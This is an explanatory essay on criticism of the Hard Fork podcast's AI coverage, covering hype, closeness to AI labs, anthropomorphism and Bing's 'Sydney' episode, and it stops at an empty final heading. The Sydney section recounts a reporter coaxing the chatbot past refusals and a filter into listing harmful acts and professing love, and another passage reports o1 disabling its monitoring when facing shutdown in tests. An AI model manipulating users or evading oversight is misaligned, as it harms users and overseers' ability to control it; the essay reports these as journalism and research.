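# Criticism of Hard Fork's AI coverage: hype, closeness to the labs and anthropomorphism

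## The podcast, its hosts and the three complaints

*Hard Fork* is a weekly technology podcast from the New York Times. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who runs the independent newsletter Platformer, hosted it from October 2022 to September 2026. They set out to cover the tech industry in general, but most of the show was soon about artificial intelligence, and executives from the companies building it appeared regularly.

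Critics said that Roose and Newton repeated the AI companies' own story about the future (hype), were too close to the people running those companies (access journalism), and described chatbots as if they had minds (anthropomorphism). Often, though, the critics were responding to a column Roose wrote for the Times or an essay Newton wrote for Platformer rather than to the podcast.

### How the show worked

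A new episode came out each Friday and ran a little over an hour. Most had some mix of news, product tests and guest interviews, along with comic segments such as HatGPT, a quick run through the week's odder headlines. On February 6, 2026, for example, Roose and Newton opened with the news that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was acquiring his AI company, xAI. Then they tried out Project Genie, a Google prototype that generates worlds resembling video games. They finished by interviewing Matt Schlicht, the founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

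By June 2026, The New York Times' *Hard Fork* had 200 episodes in its catalogue, about 220 hours of audio, but Roose and Newton did not host all of them. When they took a week off in March 2026, the Times filled the slot with an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show* in which Klein interviewed Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. A count of *Hard Fork*'s industry guests should exclude such episodes.

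The hosts kept the tone jokey on purpose. In *Leaving The Times*, a farewell post from June 2026, Roose wrote that they had tried above all to keep the show "a good hang." They once taped an episode at an airport gate, and they flew to Arizona to order skin cream from an Amazon delivery drone. Roose said only that the show was soon doing "respectable numbers," without giving an audience figure. He wrote that they heard from Silicon Valley chief executives, botanists in Scotland, schoolteachers in Oregon, and 11-year-olds who listened with their parents.

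### From crypto to chatbots

The name Hard Fork is left over from the original plan to cover cryptocurrency, where a hard fork is a change to a blockchain's rules that makes the new version incompatible with the old one. Newton recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) that he and Roose pitched the podcast in 2021 expecting to cover an effort to rebuild the internet on blockchains. Their first title was "Not Gonna Make It," and according to Roose, they planned a three-host roundtable on Web 3.0, meme stocks and the metaverse. The Times rejected the pitch, but the tech journalist Kara Swisher later left her Times podcast, which opened up a feed for a tech show, and the two men got the job.

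The first episode came out on October 7, 2022. AI was one topic among several in the launch announcement, Editor & Publisher's *Introducing 'Hard Fork,' a new podcast from The New York Times*, which also raised the questions of whether the metaverse would ever exist and whether social media was finished. The AI question was about what was going on with AI-generated art. Crypto was already in decline, and an early episode covered the collapse of the exchange FTX.

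OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, just under eight weeks after the first episode. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Newton wrote that after a short time using ChatGPT, he and Roose were taking LLMs, and the companies building them, "extremely seriously." Roose had already written a book on AI and had sources in the industry. In February 2023 he published a long and strange conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made him a central figure in the AI story as well as a reporter on it. The hosts eventually decided, in Roose's words, to focus "pretty much exclusively on AI."

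That meant talking to the AI labs, the handful of companies that build the most capable models. By June 2026 Roose counted two interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI, two with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and three with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Newton's list of guests is more mixed and includes academic researchers, high school teachers, students and doctors. He also wrote that from the beginning the hosts asked the executives how they planned to build their systems safely.

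Roose announced in June 2026 that he and Newton were leaving to start a company together. He expected their last episode in August, but it came out on September 18. According to the podcast's episode notes, the writer Max Read took over in October as guest host "for the next few months," with a rotating panel of New York Times reporters, and the Times was still releasing episodes at the end of that month. The criticism concerns the years when Roose and Newton were hosts.

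Their new show, *Machine Gods*, launched in the week of October 19, 2026. It has been about AI from the start, comes out twice a week and is made primarily for YouTube, with a radio version planned for early 2027. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reported that NPR, the American public radio network, handles distribution and ad sales, while the hosts each own half of the company. For the second episode, the hosts invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) called their approach "AI realism" and presented it as a continuation of their work at *Hard Fork*. The old complaints are therefore still relevant to the hosts' current work, even though they have changed employers.

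### Podcast, column, newsletter

During the *Hard Fork* years each man had a second platform, and the second platforms were quite different from each other.

Roose wrote The Shift, a Times column on technology, business and culture that appeared under the paper's name and went through its editors. That arrangement ended with the move. Roush (2026), in *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic*, reported in September that Roose was becoming a contributing writer at the magazine. His book *The AGI Chronicles* followed in October. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Newton owns Platformer, which he founded in 2020 after leaving the tech site The Verge. It was separate from the Times and remains separate from Machine Gods.

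Roose has argued that podcasting changes what a journalist can say. In Longform's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose*, he said that print pieces "feel so permanent, they feel so definitive," whereas podcast hosts can return to a subject and change their minds, or admit that they don't yet know what to make of something. That is a reasonable argument for judging a spoken guess less harshly than a published column, but a listener who misses the later correction will have heard only the guess.

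Critics still treated the three outlets as one, and the hosts made that easy. Roose wrote about his Bing conversation in the Times, but Newton, in his history of the podcast, treats it as a landmark for the show. In March 2026 Roose discussed on *Hard Fork* his reporting on "tokenmaxxing," the practice of ranking employees by how much AI they use. Platformer published the founding statement of Machine Gods under both hosts' names. Someone who followed both men would have come across the same story in two or three places within a week, and might not remember where.

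Treating Newton's newsletter, Platformer, as part of the podcast assigns responsibility to the wrong people, because the Times did not publish it and Roose did not write it. The two hosts also say they disagree about some things, which was part of the show's appeal. If Newton scolds AI skeptics in his newsletter, that is evidence about him, and a critic would still need examples from the podcast to show that it treated skeptics badly.

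### The three charges

**Hype** is coverage that presents a technology's powers or prospects as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. Suppose a chatbot passes a bar exam, and a reporter writes that lawyers will be out of work in two years. That forecast is hype, because most of a lawyer's work is nothing like an exam. It might be fair to write only that this could happen. Hype can also be frightening. A machine able to cause a catastrophe would have to be very powerful, so a story about that danger can make a product look about as impressive as an admiring story can. The charge of hype is especially awkward for *Hard Fork* because the Times advertised the show as a remedy. The blurb for its trailer, The New York Times' *What's a Hard Fork?* (2022), includes the questions "What's real? What's hype?"

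**Access journalism** is reporting that depends on interviews with powerful people and that readers suspect of going easy on them to keep those interviews. A reporter who has waited months for an hour with a chief executive might drop a question about a pending lawsuit for fear of not getting another interview. This can happen without anyone lying, and it is hard to prove because the evidence is a question that nobody asked. Broadcasters also openly advertise their access. NPR (2026) promised audiences "access to the leaders actively shaping the future of technology" when it announced Machine Gods.

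Newton has described the danger better than most critics, though he was writing about crypto. He said he remains "haunted by the fear" that if *Hard Fork* had started a little earlier, Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder later convicted of fraud, would have come on the show and "beguiled us." People who make the access charge think the heads of the AI labs have done something similar. The comparison is unkind and may well be unfair, since FTX's business rested on a fraud and ChatGPT exists and works. But Newton worried that a charming founder would win over two friendly hosts, and that could happen even with an honest founder.

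**Anthropomorphism** is describing a machine as if it had human feelings, wishes or intentions. "The chatbot got jealous" is an example, if all that anyone observed was a program producing the kind of text a jealous person might write. In his farewell post, Roose playfully calls Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, "an ensouled pile of matrix multiplications" that he had enlisted as a career advisor. "Ensouled" is a joke, and "matrix multiplications" is about as mechanical a description as a critic could want. But a few words later Claude "assures" Roose that his nerves are normal, and that verb is easy to miss. Most anthropomorphism in tech writing is in ordinary verbs like this one, which is why writers find it so hard to avoid and why some of them think the complaint is pedantic.

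The three complaints are separate, and proving one does not prove another. A reporter who has dinner with a lab's executives every week can still be right that their new model writes working software, and avoiding all contact with the industry would not stop a reporter from wrongly dismissing that model as a toy. An article can say that a chatbot "lied" and still be harshly critical of the company that made it. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, which Newton discloses at the top of columns that mention AI. Readers have good reason to care about that relationship, but it does not show whether a particular prediction in Platformer is sound.

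The three complaints also require different evidence. Testing a charge of hype means comparing the journalist's predictions with what the technology later did, which can take years and can prove either side wrong. The evidence about access is in the interviews, including what the hosts asked and which claims they left unchallenged, and in any personal or financial ties. For anthropomorphism, anyone can read the wording, and the dispute is over whether it misled people.

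Critics who make all three complaints usually connect them. They argue that the labs talk about their products as minds in the making, and that reporters who depend on the labs for interviews pick up the vocabulary. In their view, once readers are used to hearing that a chatbot "thinks" and "wants," a forecast of superhuman AI sounds less like a sales pitch. This is plausible, but embarrassing quotations alone would not establish that one thing causes the next.

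### Who the critics are

The critics come from different camps. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, come from AI ethics. They object to treating text-predicting software as a mind and to talk of future superintelligence that distracts from harms people suffer now. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a technical skeptic who has argued for years that LLMs have flaws that more data and computing power will not fix.

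A looser group writes about technology from the perspective of workers or with a focus on the industry's finances. Brian Merchant wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites. Paris Marx hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, Edward Ongweso Jr. co-hosts *This Machine Kills*, and Ed Zitron attacks the economics of the AI boom in his newsletter and podcast. They tend to ask who profits, who loses work, and whether the companies can ever earn back what they spend. Media critics are more interested in the journalism than the technology, and ask about sourcing, disclosure and conflicts of interest.

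When they launched Machine Gods, Newton and Roose described the debate more simply, as a spectrum with skeptics at one end ("think Gary Marcus or Emily Bender") and accelerationists, who want government to push the technology forward as fast as possible, at the other. They wrote that the skeptics start from the proposition that flaws in LLMs will keep them from reaching anything like superintelligence. That description fits Marcus fairly well but Bender less well, because much of her criticism concerns systems already in use and would still apply however capable the next model was. The labor writers and media critics are hard to place anywhere on this spectrum.

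It also has no obvious place for the last group, safety-focused listeners, who follow AI news mainly because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Zitron thinks the hosts take the labs' grand predictions too seriously, but these listeners may think the hosts treat them too lightly when a comic segment comes next.

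## The Sydney conversation and the charge of anthropomorphism

On the evening of February 14, 2023, Roose spent two hours testing the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. Most arguments about whether he treats chatbots as if they had minds go back to that conversation. Two days later, the Times published his article, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), with the full transcript, so readers can compare the two.

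### The conversation in order

Roose began by asking who he was talking to, and the answer was Bing. When he asked for its internal code name, the reply was that this was confidential, so he guessed "Sydney," which was already public. He got another refusal when he asked to see the chatbot's rules. He asked whether it wished it could change any of them, and the answer was no. When he asked what new ability it would like, the answer was seeing images and videos. He then asked whether it had a lot of anxiety. The answer was again no, but when he pressed, it produced a complaint about people who make harmful requests.

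Then Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self," the part of the psyche that people hide, and asked what the chatbot's was like. The chatbot answered with its most direct denial in the transcript: "I don't think I have a persona or an ego or a psyche." But in the same reply it suggested that a shadow self might be the part of it that wanted to see images or change the rules. Roose repeated those two wishes back and told the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible." It wrote "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive," after saying that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment."

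He praised the chatbot for being "honest and vulnerable" and asked it to stay in character a little longer. It produced a long speech about wanting to be human. When he asked what destructive act the shadow self might enjoy, it produced a list, which a safety filter deleted. He tried again, stressing that the question was hypothetical and would break no rules, and the second list stayed on the screen: deleting Bing's data, hacking websites, spreading misinformation, and scamming users. He then asked for the shadow self's "ultimate fantasy." The answer included a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, and the filter deleted it too.

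The chatbot's replies then included requests to change the subject. Roose asked it, "as a friend," to keep going. The next replies called him pushy and manipulative and told him to go away. He apologized, the replies became friendly again, and he asked which Microsoft and OpenAI employees it liked. The chatbot invented three, Alice, Bob and Carol, and a story about Alice baking a cake with salt instead of sugar. Roose couldn't find them on the companies' websites. He suggested to the chatbot that its makers were scared it would "become too powerful and betray them," and the conversation turned to hacking.

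The chatbot ended one of its replies about hacking by asking Roose whether he believed, trusted and liked it. He answered, "i trust you and i like you!" The chatbot then offered him a secret, among other things, and he asked for "something you've never told anyone." The secret was that it was Sydney and was in love with him.

Roose tried to change the subject to the chatbot's new role in search, then to movies, then to programming languages, but each time its replies returned to love. When he mentioned that he was married, it replied that he was unhappy in the marriage. Only a request for help buying a rake got an ordinary answer. He thanked "Sydney" for it, and when the chatbot offered another topic, he wrote, "no, but i get the feeling you do." The chatbot then began declaring its love again.

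### How the Times told it

Roose's article covers most of this in the right order, and he was candid about much of it. He wrote that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone," that most people would never use it this way, and that it could not carry out any of the acts it described. He presented its dark thoughts as ones the shadow self would have if it existed. Near the end he wrote, "In the light of day, I know that Sydney is not sentient."

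Roose also wrote that the chatbot's declaration of love came "out of nowhere," which is partly right. He had not flirted or mentioned romance. But he had just told the chatbot that he liked and trusted it and had asked it for a secret, which the article does not mention.

Roose's vocabulary is the bigger problem. He wrote that Sydney "fixated" on love, "didn't take it well" when he contradicted it, and became an "obsessive stalker." He did hedge his most famous comparison, to a moody teenager trapped in a search engine, by saying he knew how crazy it sounded. The Times hedged less in presenting the transcript. The headline was "I Want to Be Alive," and the summary beneath it listed a desire to be destructive and a love for Roose, without the "if" or any mention of a shadow self. The introduction said that the chatbot "identifies not as Bing but as Sydney."

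The New York Times also covered the story heavily. Fortune (2023) noted that it ran on the front page. *Hard Fork* covered it the next day in *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* (The New York Times, 2023), with a blurb promising a conversation that "turns romantic and bizarre." *The Daily*, the paper's main news podcast, had Roose on twice that week and then re-ran the *Hard Fork* episode, according to The New York Times. A follow-up episode of *Hard Fork* discussed how to talk about the power of language models. Other outlets were no more restrained. The newsletter Disconnect complained that the media had "gone mad publishing chatbot transcripts," and ran a spoof of one.

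### Why the replies went that way

An LLM bases its predictions on all the text it is given. Before Roose's greeting, Bing's model had already been given a page of instructions from Microsoft that users could not see. McGregor (2023) printed a version of these instructions that users had extracted, with nearly forty rules, in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, an analysis for the AI Incident Database, which catalogues harms and failures of AI systems. McGregor cautioned that this version might not match the original exactly.

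Sydney's rules explain much of what seems mysterious in the first half hour of the transcript. One rule was that Sydney should be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging." When Roose asked how it felt about its rules, the chatbot replied that they helped it to be those four things, in the same order. Its wish to see images echoes a rule that the chat window could not display them. The chatbot also told him that a user had once requested a joke that would hurt a group of people. Another rule covers such requests in nearly the same words, and there is no reason to think the incident happened.

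McGregor compares the rest to improvisational comedy, where performers accept whatever premise a partner offers and build on it. Microsoft supplied a cheerful search assistant, Roose supplied a dark hidden self, and the model had to continue a scene containing both. Each reply then became part of the text the model used to produce the next one. McGregor thinks the filter's canned refusals were probably added to that text too, which would explain why the chatbot's replies became reluctant after each deletion and less so as Roose kept typing.

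In *You've never talked to a language model*, Ben Schmidt (2023) argues that people who chat with a chatbot are not talking to the model. The model is closer to the author of a character, and it could just as well write the human's lines. Schmidt compares this to chess, where turning the board around in the middle of a game would confuse two human players but make no difference to two chess engines. On this account, Sydney kept returning to love because, in most stories, a character who has just confessed a secret passion does not start discussing Python. The confession stayed in the text and kept influencing the replies even when the subject changed.

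McGregor's account explains the general pattern well, but Roose's conversation less well. McGregor holds that every reply follows from the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of how people write online, but that last category could cover almost anything. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had professed love. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce other testers' strange results by copying their prompts, but this never seemed to work.

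### Bender, Pirate Wires and Defector

In May 2025, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna discussed their book *The AI Con* (2025) on the linguistics podcast The Vocal Fries. Bender explained that words do not contain meaning. Listeners use them as clues, along with everything they know about the speaker and the situation, to work out what the speaker means. She said people do this by reflex, so when they read fluent text from a chatbot, they imagine a mind behind it and credit it with sense they made themselves. She called it "unconscionable" that companies have their chatbots write "I."

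If Bender is right, knowing how an LLM works does not stop people from reflexively anthropomorphizing it, and Roose is an example. He had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots and knew that they predict words, but he still had trouble sleeping after the conversation. Bender concluded that he had entered a long piece of interactive fiction and forgotten that it was fiction. That seems a fair account of his evening, but it is less fair to his article, in which he wrote that his own questions might have provoked the chatbot's responses.

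A week after the article, the tech publication Pirate Wires argued that Roose had wanted a scary robot story, had asked for one until he got it, and had then reported it as news: "Kevin is making scary faces in a mirror." Plenty in the transcript supports this charge. The chatbot expressed dark wishes only after Roose had introduced the shadow self, suggested what it might want, and told the chatbot to be as unfiltered as possible. After it listed destructive acts, he asked for something darker. Pirate Wires also complained that Roose never explained how the chatbot works. It had looked for an explanation in his tweets and on the transcript page, but he had put a short one in the article. Pirate Wires's own explanation was worse, since it described the chatbot as looking up what people had written and summarizing it, "googling itself." Bing could search the web, and did so for Jung, but the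 model could compose its complaints and confessions without looking anything up.

Roose's prompting cannot explain everything that testers saw that month. Marvin von Hagen, who had posted the chatbot's rules on Twitter, got the reply "My rules are more important than not harming you" without bringing up Jung. Fortune reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the new Bing launched.

In 2024, Albert Burneko attacked a different column. After OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model with a quick and expressive voice, Roose (2024), in *Artificial intelligence's 'Her' era has just arrived*, compared it to *Her*, the film in which a lonely man falls in love with his voice assistant. Roose wrote that chatbots with "playful intelligence, basic emotional intuition" were on the way. He found it telling that OpenAI's staff talked to ChatGPT as if it were a person.

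Burneko found this less telling. In Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?*, a funny and abusive post, he compared Roose's reaction to being struck by how much the actors in a T-Mobile commercial seem to like T-Mobile. There is a serious objection among the insults. "Intuition" is a large claim about a machine, and Roose made it in his own voice, based on a sales demonstration, before the public could try the product. A voice that drops to a whisper for a bedtime story is evidence of good engineering, but the demo could not show whether anything deserving the word "intuition" lay behind it.

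Burneko overreached elsewhere. He wrote that the column's only caution was an "if" about the accuracy of the demos, but at the top of his post he quotes Roose saying that the staff knew they were "summoning statistical predictions" and might have been putting on a show. He also wrote that Roose thought Bing had fallen in love with him, which Roose denied in the Sydney article. Still, he picked the right column to attack, because Roose had only a stage demonstration of GPT-4o to go on, whereas for the Sydney story he had used the product for two hours and the Times had published all its replies.

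### The column on AI welfare

In April 2025 Roose wrote a New York Times column, *If A.I. Systems Become Conscious, Should They Have Rights?*, about Anthropic's research on "model welfare," the study of whether AI systems might become conscious and deserve some moral consideration. Kyle Fish, the company's first AI welfare researcher, put the chance that a current system was conscious at perhaps 15 percent. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, warned that a chatbot's statements about its feelings prove little, because the company can train a model to deny having feelings or to speculate about them at length. Roose thought the research was fine as long as it didn't detract from keeping people safe, and wrote that he would save his deepest concern for "carbon-based life-forms."

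Social media users responded with jokes. Ingram, in *What should we do if an AI becomes conscious?*, collected some of them, including the writer Daniel Kibblesmith's question "Does my toaster miss me when I'm at work?", and wrote that anyone judging by the reaction would think Roose had written "credulous claptrap." Hanna also mocked the column on The Vocal Fries. She said it was about whether to care about AI's "fee-fees," added that she had skimmed it, and paraphrased Roose as insisting that Sydney had been trying to hit on him. Roose makes no such claim in the column, where he writes that it is hard to argue that today's systems are conscious.

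A better objection is that both of the people Roose interviewed for the column worked at Anthropic. The skeptics in it are unnamed "critics" who "might dismiss" the idea. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* described the result as a "sympathetic interview" that gave Anthropic's program a significant boost. An AI company can benefit when a newspaper asks whether its product is becoming a person, so the piece would have been better with an interview with a linguist or neuroscientist who had no stake in the answer.

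### The hosts' replies

Roose's main defense has been that he never claimed Sydney was sentient. On *Hard Fork* in July 2026, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Do Social Media Bans Work?* (2026), he recalled months of emails calling him an idiot for thinking it was, when "I wasn't even saying it was sentient or conscious." He is right that the article doesn't say this. But months of such emails also suggest that many people got the wrong idea from the story, probably partly because of its headline and verbs.

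In his other reply, Roose concedes less. A year after the conversation, he wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that Microsoft had been right to pull Sydney back. But he also regretted that the backlash had scared companies into making their chatbots dull, and wondered whether people would be better off with "a little more humanity in our chatbots." He and Bender both say that Sydney was not sentient. Their real disagreement is over whether companies should build software that seems to be someone. Bender thinks they should stop, while Roose would like them to do it better, with guardrails.

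Newton takes a harder line, writing in his September 2026 history of the show that the ridicule of Roose previewed how commentators would keep twisting themselves "into pretzels to deny that anything important was happening" with LLMs. That description fits Burneko, who called an LLM little more than a program that scrapes a database for realistic responses. It fits the other three critics much less well, because they thought something important was happening and that Roose had described it badly. Pirate Wires called discussion of AI's real dangers important, and McGregor called the new capabilities incredible. Schmidt wrote that seeing chatbots as fictional characters did not make them harmless, and worried about people "getting lost" in them.

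### What the episode showed without any feelings

People concerned with AI safety were worried by Sydney's behavior, regardless of whether it felt anything. Microsoft had instructed the model to be positive and avoid controversy, but it threatened some testers and courted another. Scott called the conversation "part of the learning process" and said such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab." To a safety researcher, that sounds like an admission that Microsoft had released a model it could not predict or reliably control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, criticized Roose's conduct but still thought there was a story. He covered it in *AI #1*, a 2023 roundup, under the heading "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story."

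On the safety reading, wording also matters because it affects who gets blamed. McGregor argued that the public should treat a chatbot's output as the doing of whoever is responsible for moderating it, and that the great danger is in assigning moral weight and blame to the chatbot itself. When Roose wrote in 2024 that Sydney "went rogue," he made it sound as if Microsoft wasn't responsible.

Anyone can confirm from the transcript that Sydney's replies returned to love through several changes of subject. The claim that Sydney loved Roose is about feelings rather than behavior, and the only evidence for it is what the chatbot wrote about itself, in a conversation where it had also presented Alice and her cake as real.

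Such testimony is not much easier to use when it comes from newer models. Robert Long, who studies AI welfare, told Luisa Rodriguez that Claude was very prone to describing loneliness between conversations, and that there were reasons to wonder, "Do you really, though?" The philosopher Jeff Sebo, the guest on that July 2026 *Hard Fork* episode, proposed combining three kinds of evidence: how a model behaves, how it works inside, and how its developers trained it. In 2023 the public had only the first kind for Sydney. Sebo also said that mistakes in either direction are harmful, because people may form unhealthy attachments to AI systems that have no minds, or mistreat systems that do have them, as factory farming mistreated animals.

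Researchers' understanding of how models work internally has also changed since 2023. The hosts had invited Sebo because Anthropic's researchers had just described an internal workspace in Claude that resembles, in some respects, one theory of how human thought works. The researchers did not claim that this made Claude conscious. Newton took it to mean that models had come a long way from "pure next-token prediction." If he is right, critics can no longer dismiss a model's abilities by saying that it only predicts text, though this would not show that a model means it when it writes "I love you."

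People can get attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is. Roose predicted in the GPT-4o column that some users would "inevitably fall in love," and eight months later The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025) described one who did. The woman, who went by Ayrin, had herself instructed ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and to be "dominant, possessive and protective." She called it a fun experiment, "but then you start getting attached." According to FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025), which summarized the newspaper's follow-up, by the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT, was still paying $200 a month for it, and had developed feelings for a man who had an AI partner of his own. One case cannot show how common such attachment is, but it supports Bender's point that the reflex is strong and Roose's view that the effect was worth writing about.

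Behavior matters more as companies give models the means to act. In 2023 Roose could reassure readers that Bing was only able to talk about hacking. In September 2026 Newton joked about "the rogue agent swarm that escaped from OpenAI to hack Hugging Face," a company that hosts AI models, and asked whether the agents had merely been trying to co-found a message board. People can ask OpenAI how the agents got out without knowing what, if anything, the agents wanted.

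## The charge of hype and the hosts' answers

The longest public argument about hype started in Newton's newsletter, Platformer. In November 2024 he and Roose attended the Curve, a Berkeley conference where AI engineers, safety researchers and policy people spent a weekend on questions such as whether AI threatens human survival. Newton came back thinking that critics outside the industry had lost touch with the worried people inside it. He made that case in December in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which infuriated many skeptics.

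### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"

Newton wrote that AI's critics are either outsiders, who think it "is fake and sucks," or insiders, who think it "is real and dangerous." He sided with the insiders. He used "AI" to mean generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, and "real" to mean that it would probably sustain a large and profitable industry.

He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and to the quarter of a trillion dollars that tech companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year. He granted that investors sometimes get a whole sector wrong, but said they are usually right. He also listed ten things AI had done in 2024, including halving customers' scam losses at an Australian bank, by the bank's own account, and helping piece together fragments of the *Epic of Gilgamesh*. As evidence of AI's danger, he cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When the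 testers' materials indicated that o1 was being monitored and faced a shutdown, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases.

Newton's best argument was that critics change their standards as models improve. Marcus had published puzzles that defeated GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, and GPT-4 later solved them all. Marcus told him by email that companies had probably trained the newer models on those examples, and that the models still failed on slight variations. He was also unimpressed by the upward trend, writing, "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't."

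### What the skeptics objected to

Marcus complained the next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that Newton had given him someone else's opinions. Newton had associated him with the view that superintelligence may never arrive and that LLMs will soon fade as NFTs, the digital collectibles of the crypto boom, did. Marcus expects AGI to come, though later and with new ideas, and he expects LLMs to survive as one tool among several. He also thinks LLMs are dangerous now, partly because their carelessness with facts makes them well suited to propaganda.

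Newton did report further down that Marcus expects powerful AI, and conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly." Readers who got that far would have learned Marcus's position, but the concession left the essay with no named member of the "fake and sucks" camp. Marcus also suspected that several items on Newton's list came from special-purpose systems with little or no generative AI. If so, they didn't support the essay's argument, because it had just defined AI as generative AI.

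Edward Ongweso Jr. cared less about who believed what. In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024), he accused Newton of relying on press releases and product launches while ignoring the companies' finances. A count of users doesn't explain why people use a product, or which employers are imposing it on their staff. Ongweso called the result "indistinguishable from corporate copy," in a passage that Marcus quoted with approval in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. Ongweso had a point about the spending, since a company's willingness to bet on AI is weak evidence that the bet will pay off. He later developed an account of the interests behind that spending, which he calls the Silicon Valley Consensus and discussed in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026).

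The most useful objection came from Dave Karpf, a George Washington University professor who called *Hard Fork* "great" and Newton's reporting generally excellent. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he described two ways a new technology can do damage. It can work as intended but at a scale nobody planned for, which is roughly what worried Newton, or institutions can come to depend on it while it still doesn't work.

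Karpf's example was ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and tells police where it came from. In 2012 the New York Times reported on the privacy questions it raised, on the assumption that it worked. Twelve years later the Times covered an audit that found it was wasting New York officers' time. Karpf wrote that credulous tech journalists had helped convince cities of the company's pitch.

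Karpf agreed that skeptics had been slow to admit how much AI had improved. But AI's promoters had been wrong too, as when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years. The more power a person has, the less readily Karpf forgives their bad predictions. A founder pitching a startup can be wrong without doing much harm to others, but a billionaire's forecast may draw in public money or kill a rail project.

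Paris Marx criticized the habits of tech journalism more broadly. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* argued that many of the stories on Newton's list did not support his conclusions, and that he had collected mostly positive ones. Marx also disagreed with Marcus, because he regards AGI as a science-fiction dream, and that disagreement fits awkwardly with Newton's scheme. Benjamin Riley set out to map the skeptics in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* He treated them as a diverse community and thought Newton had misjudged both who belonged to it and what they believed.

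Newton conceded little in a follow-up for paying subscribers. According to Karpf, Newton still thought the two-camp framing was fair. According to Marcus, Newton called it intellectually dishonest to deny that the models were improving rapidly. Disconnect reported that he defended himself by citing his own coverage of deepfakes. Marcus replied that no serious skeptic denied that the models had improved, only that they were still improving at the old pace. He dared Newton to have him on *Hard Fork*, along with Ongweso and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane.

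### The crypto precedent

Marx also cited a January 2024 episode of *Hard Fork* in which Newton interviewed the crypto investor Chris Dixon and said he deeply regretted having tried to "keep an open mind" about crypto. Newton said almost everything he had written on the subject was "at best irrelevant," and the worst of it was about things that lost people a lot of money. Disconnect recalled that in 2021 he had wondered whether crypto's skeptics had simply reached the age when people no longer want to understand anything new.

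Eleven months after that apology, he told a different set of skeptics that they were comforting themselves. Crypto's collapse shows that keeping an open mind can harm readers who have money at stake, though it isn't evidence about what an LLM can do. Max Read, later the show's guest host, put the challenge fairly in CJR's *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025). He wanted someone prominent who thinks AI will transform the world to explain why crypto didn't.

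Newton's newsletter, Platformer, eventually offered a short answer in the subheading of *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is*, which read "Think railroads, not crypto." Railroad manias ruined many investors but left usable track behind, so the comparison is a better defense of AI technology than of its investors.

### Roose, Read and the word "AGI"

In March 2025 Roose warned in his Times column that journalists, institutions and the public were underestimating AGI. He wrote, in a line CJR quoted, that the changes under way in AI were "bigger than most people understand." Ezra Klein, another Times columnist, had just said much the same.

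Read had started arguing with this line of thought before the column appeared. His *The AI backlash backlash* responded to Klein and to a tweet in which Roose said he paid a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously." Read himself used AI to transcribe audio, agreed that the models had become much more reliable since 2022, and found blanket dismissals of AI annoying.

He wanted journalists to give up the term AGI because it has no agreed test. One writer uses it for the birth of a superintelligence and another for software that can do office email. The only checkable definition he could find was in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. He also disliked how the word makes a gradual process seem like a single deadline, as if people can only prepare for it and then lose control once it passes.

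After Roose's column, Read told CJR that a journalist who announces that AGI is coming becomes "part of the industry," because the announcement helps companies raise money. He also disagreed that the press was underestimating AI, saying that the best-known tech columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics" and that the Times had been a huge driver of the latest round of hype. Roose may well have felt outnumbered on social media, but he was writing for one of the most influential newspapers in the world.

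Bender and Hanna take the argument about money further on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. In *AGI Funny Business (Model)*, Bender and Hanna (2024) talked with Merchant about OpenAI's early years, when the promise of AGI seemed to be the company's only business plan. As they tell it, the pitch was that the technology would someday work out for itself how to make a profit. In *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) mocked *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives by that year, for presenting the outcome as inevitable. Bender also told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that the technology is "overhyped and over promised" and doesn't do what its sellers say.

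A forecast can be right even if the person making it profits from it. But Bender, Hanna and Read do show that journalists have reason to want evidence from people who have nothing to sell.

### Critics on the show

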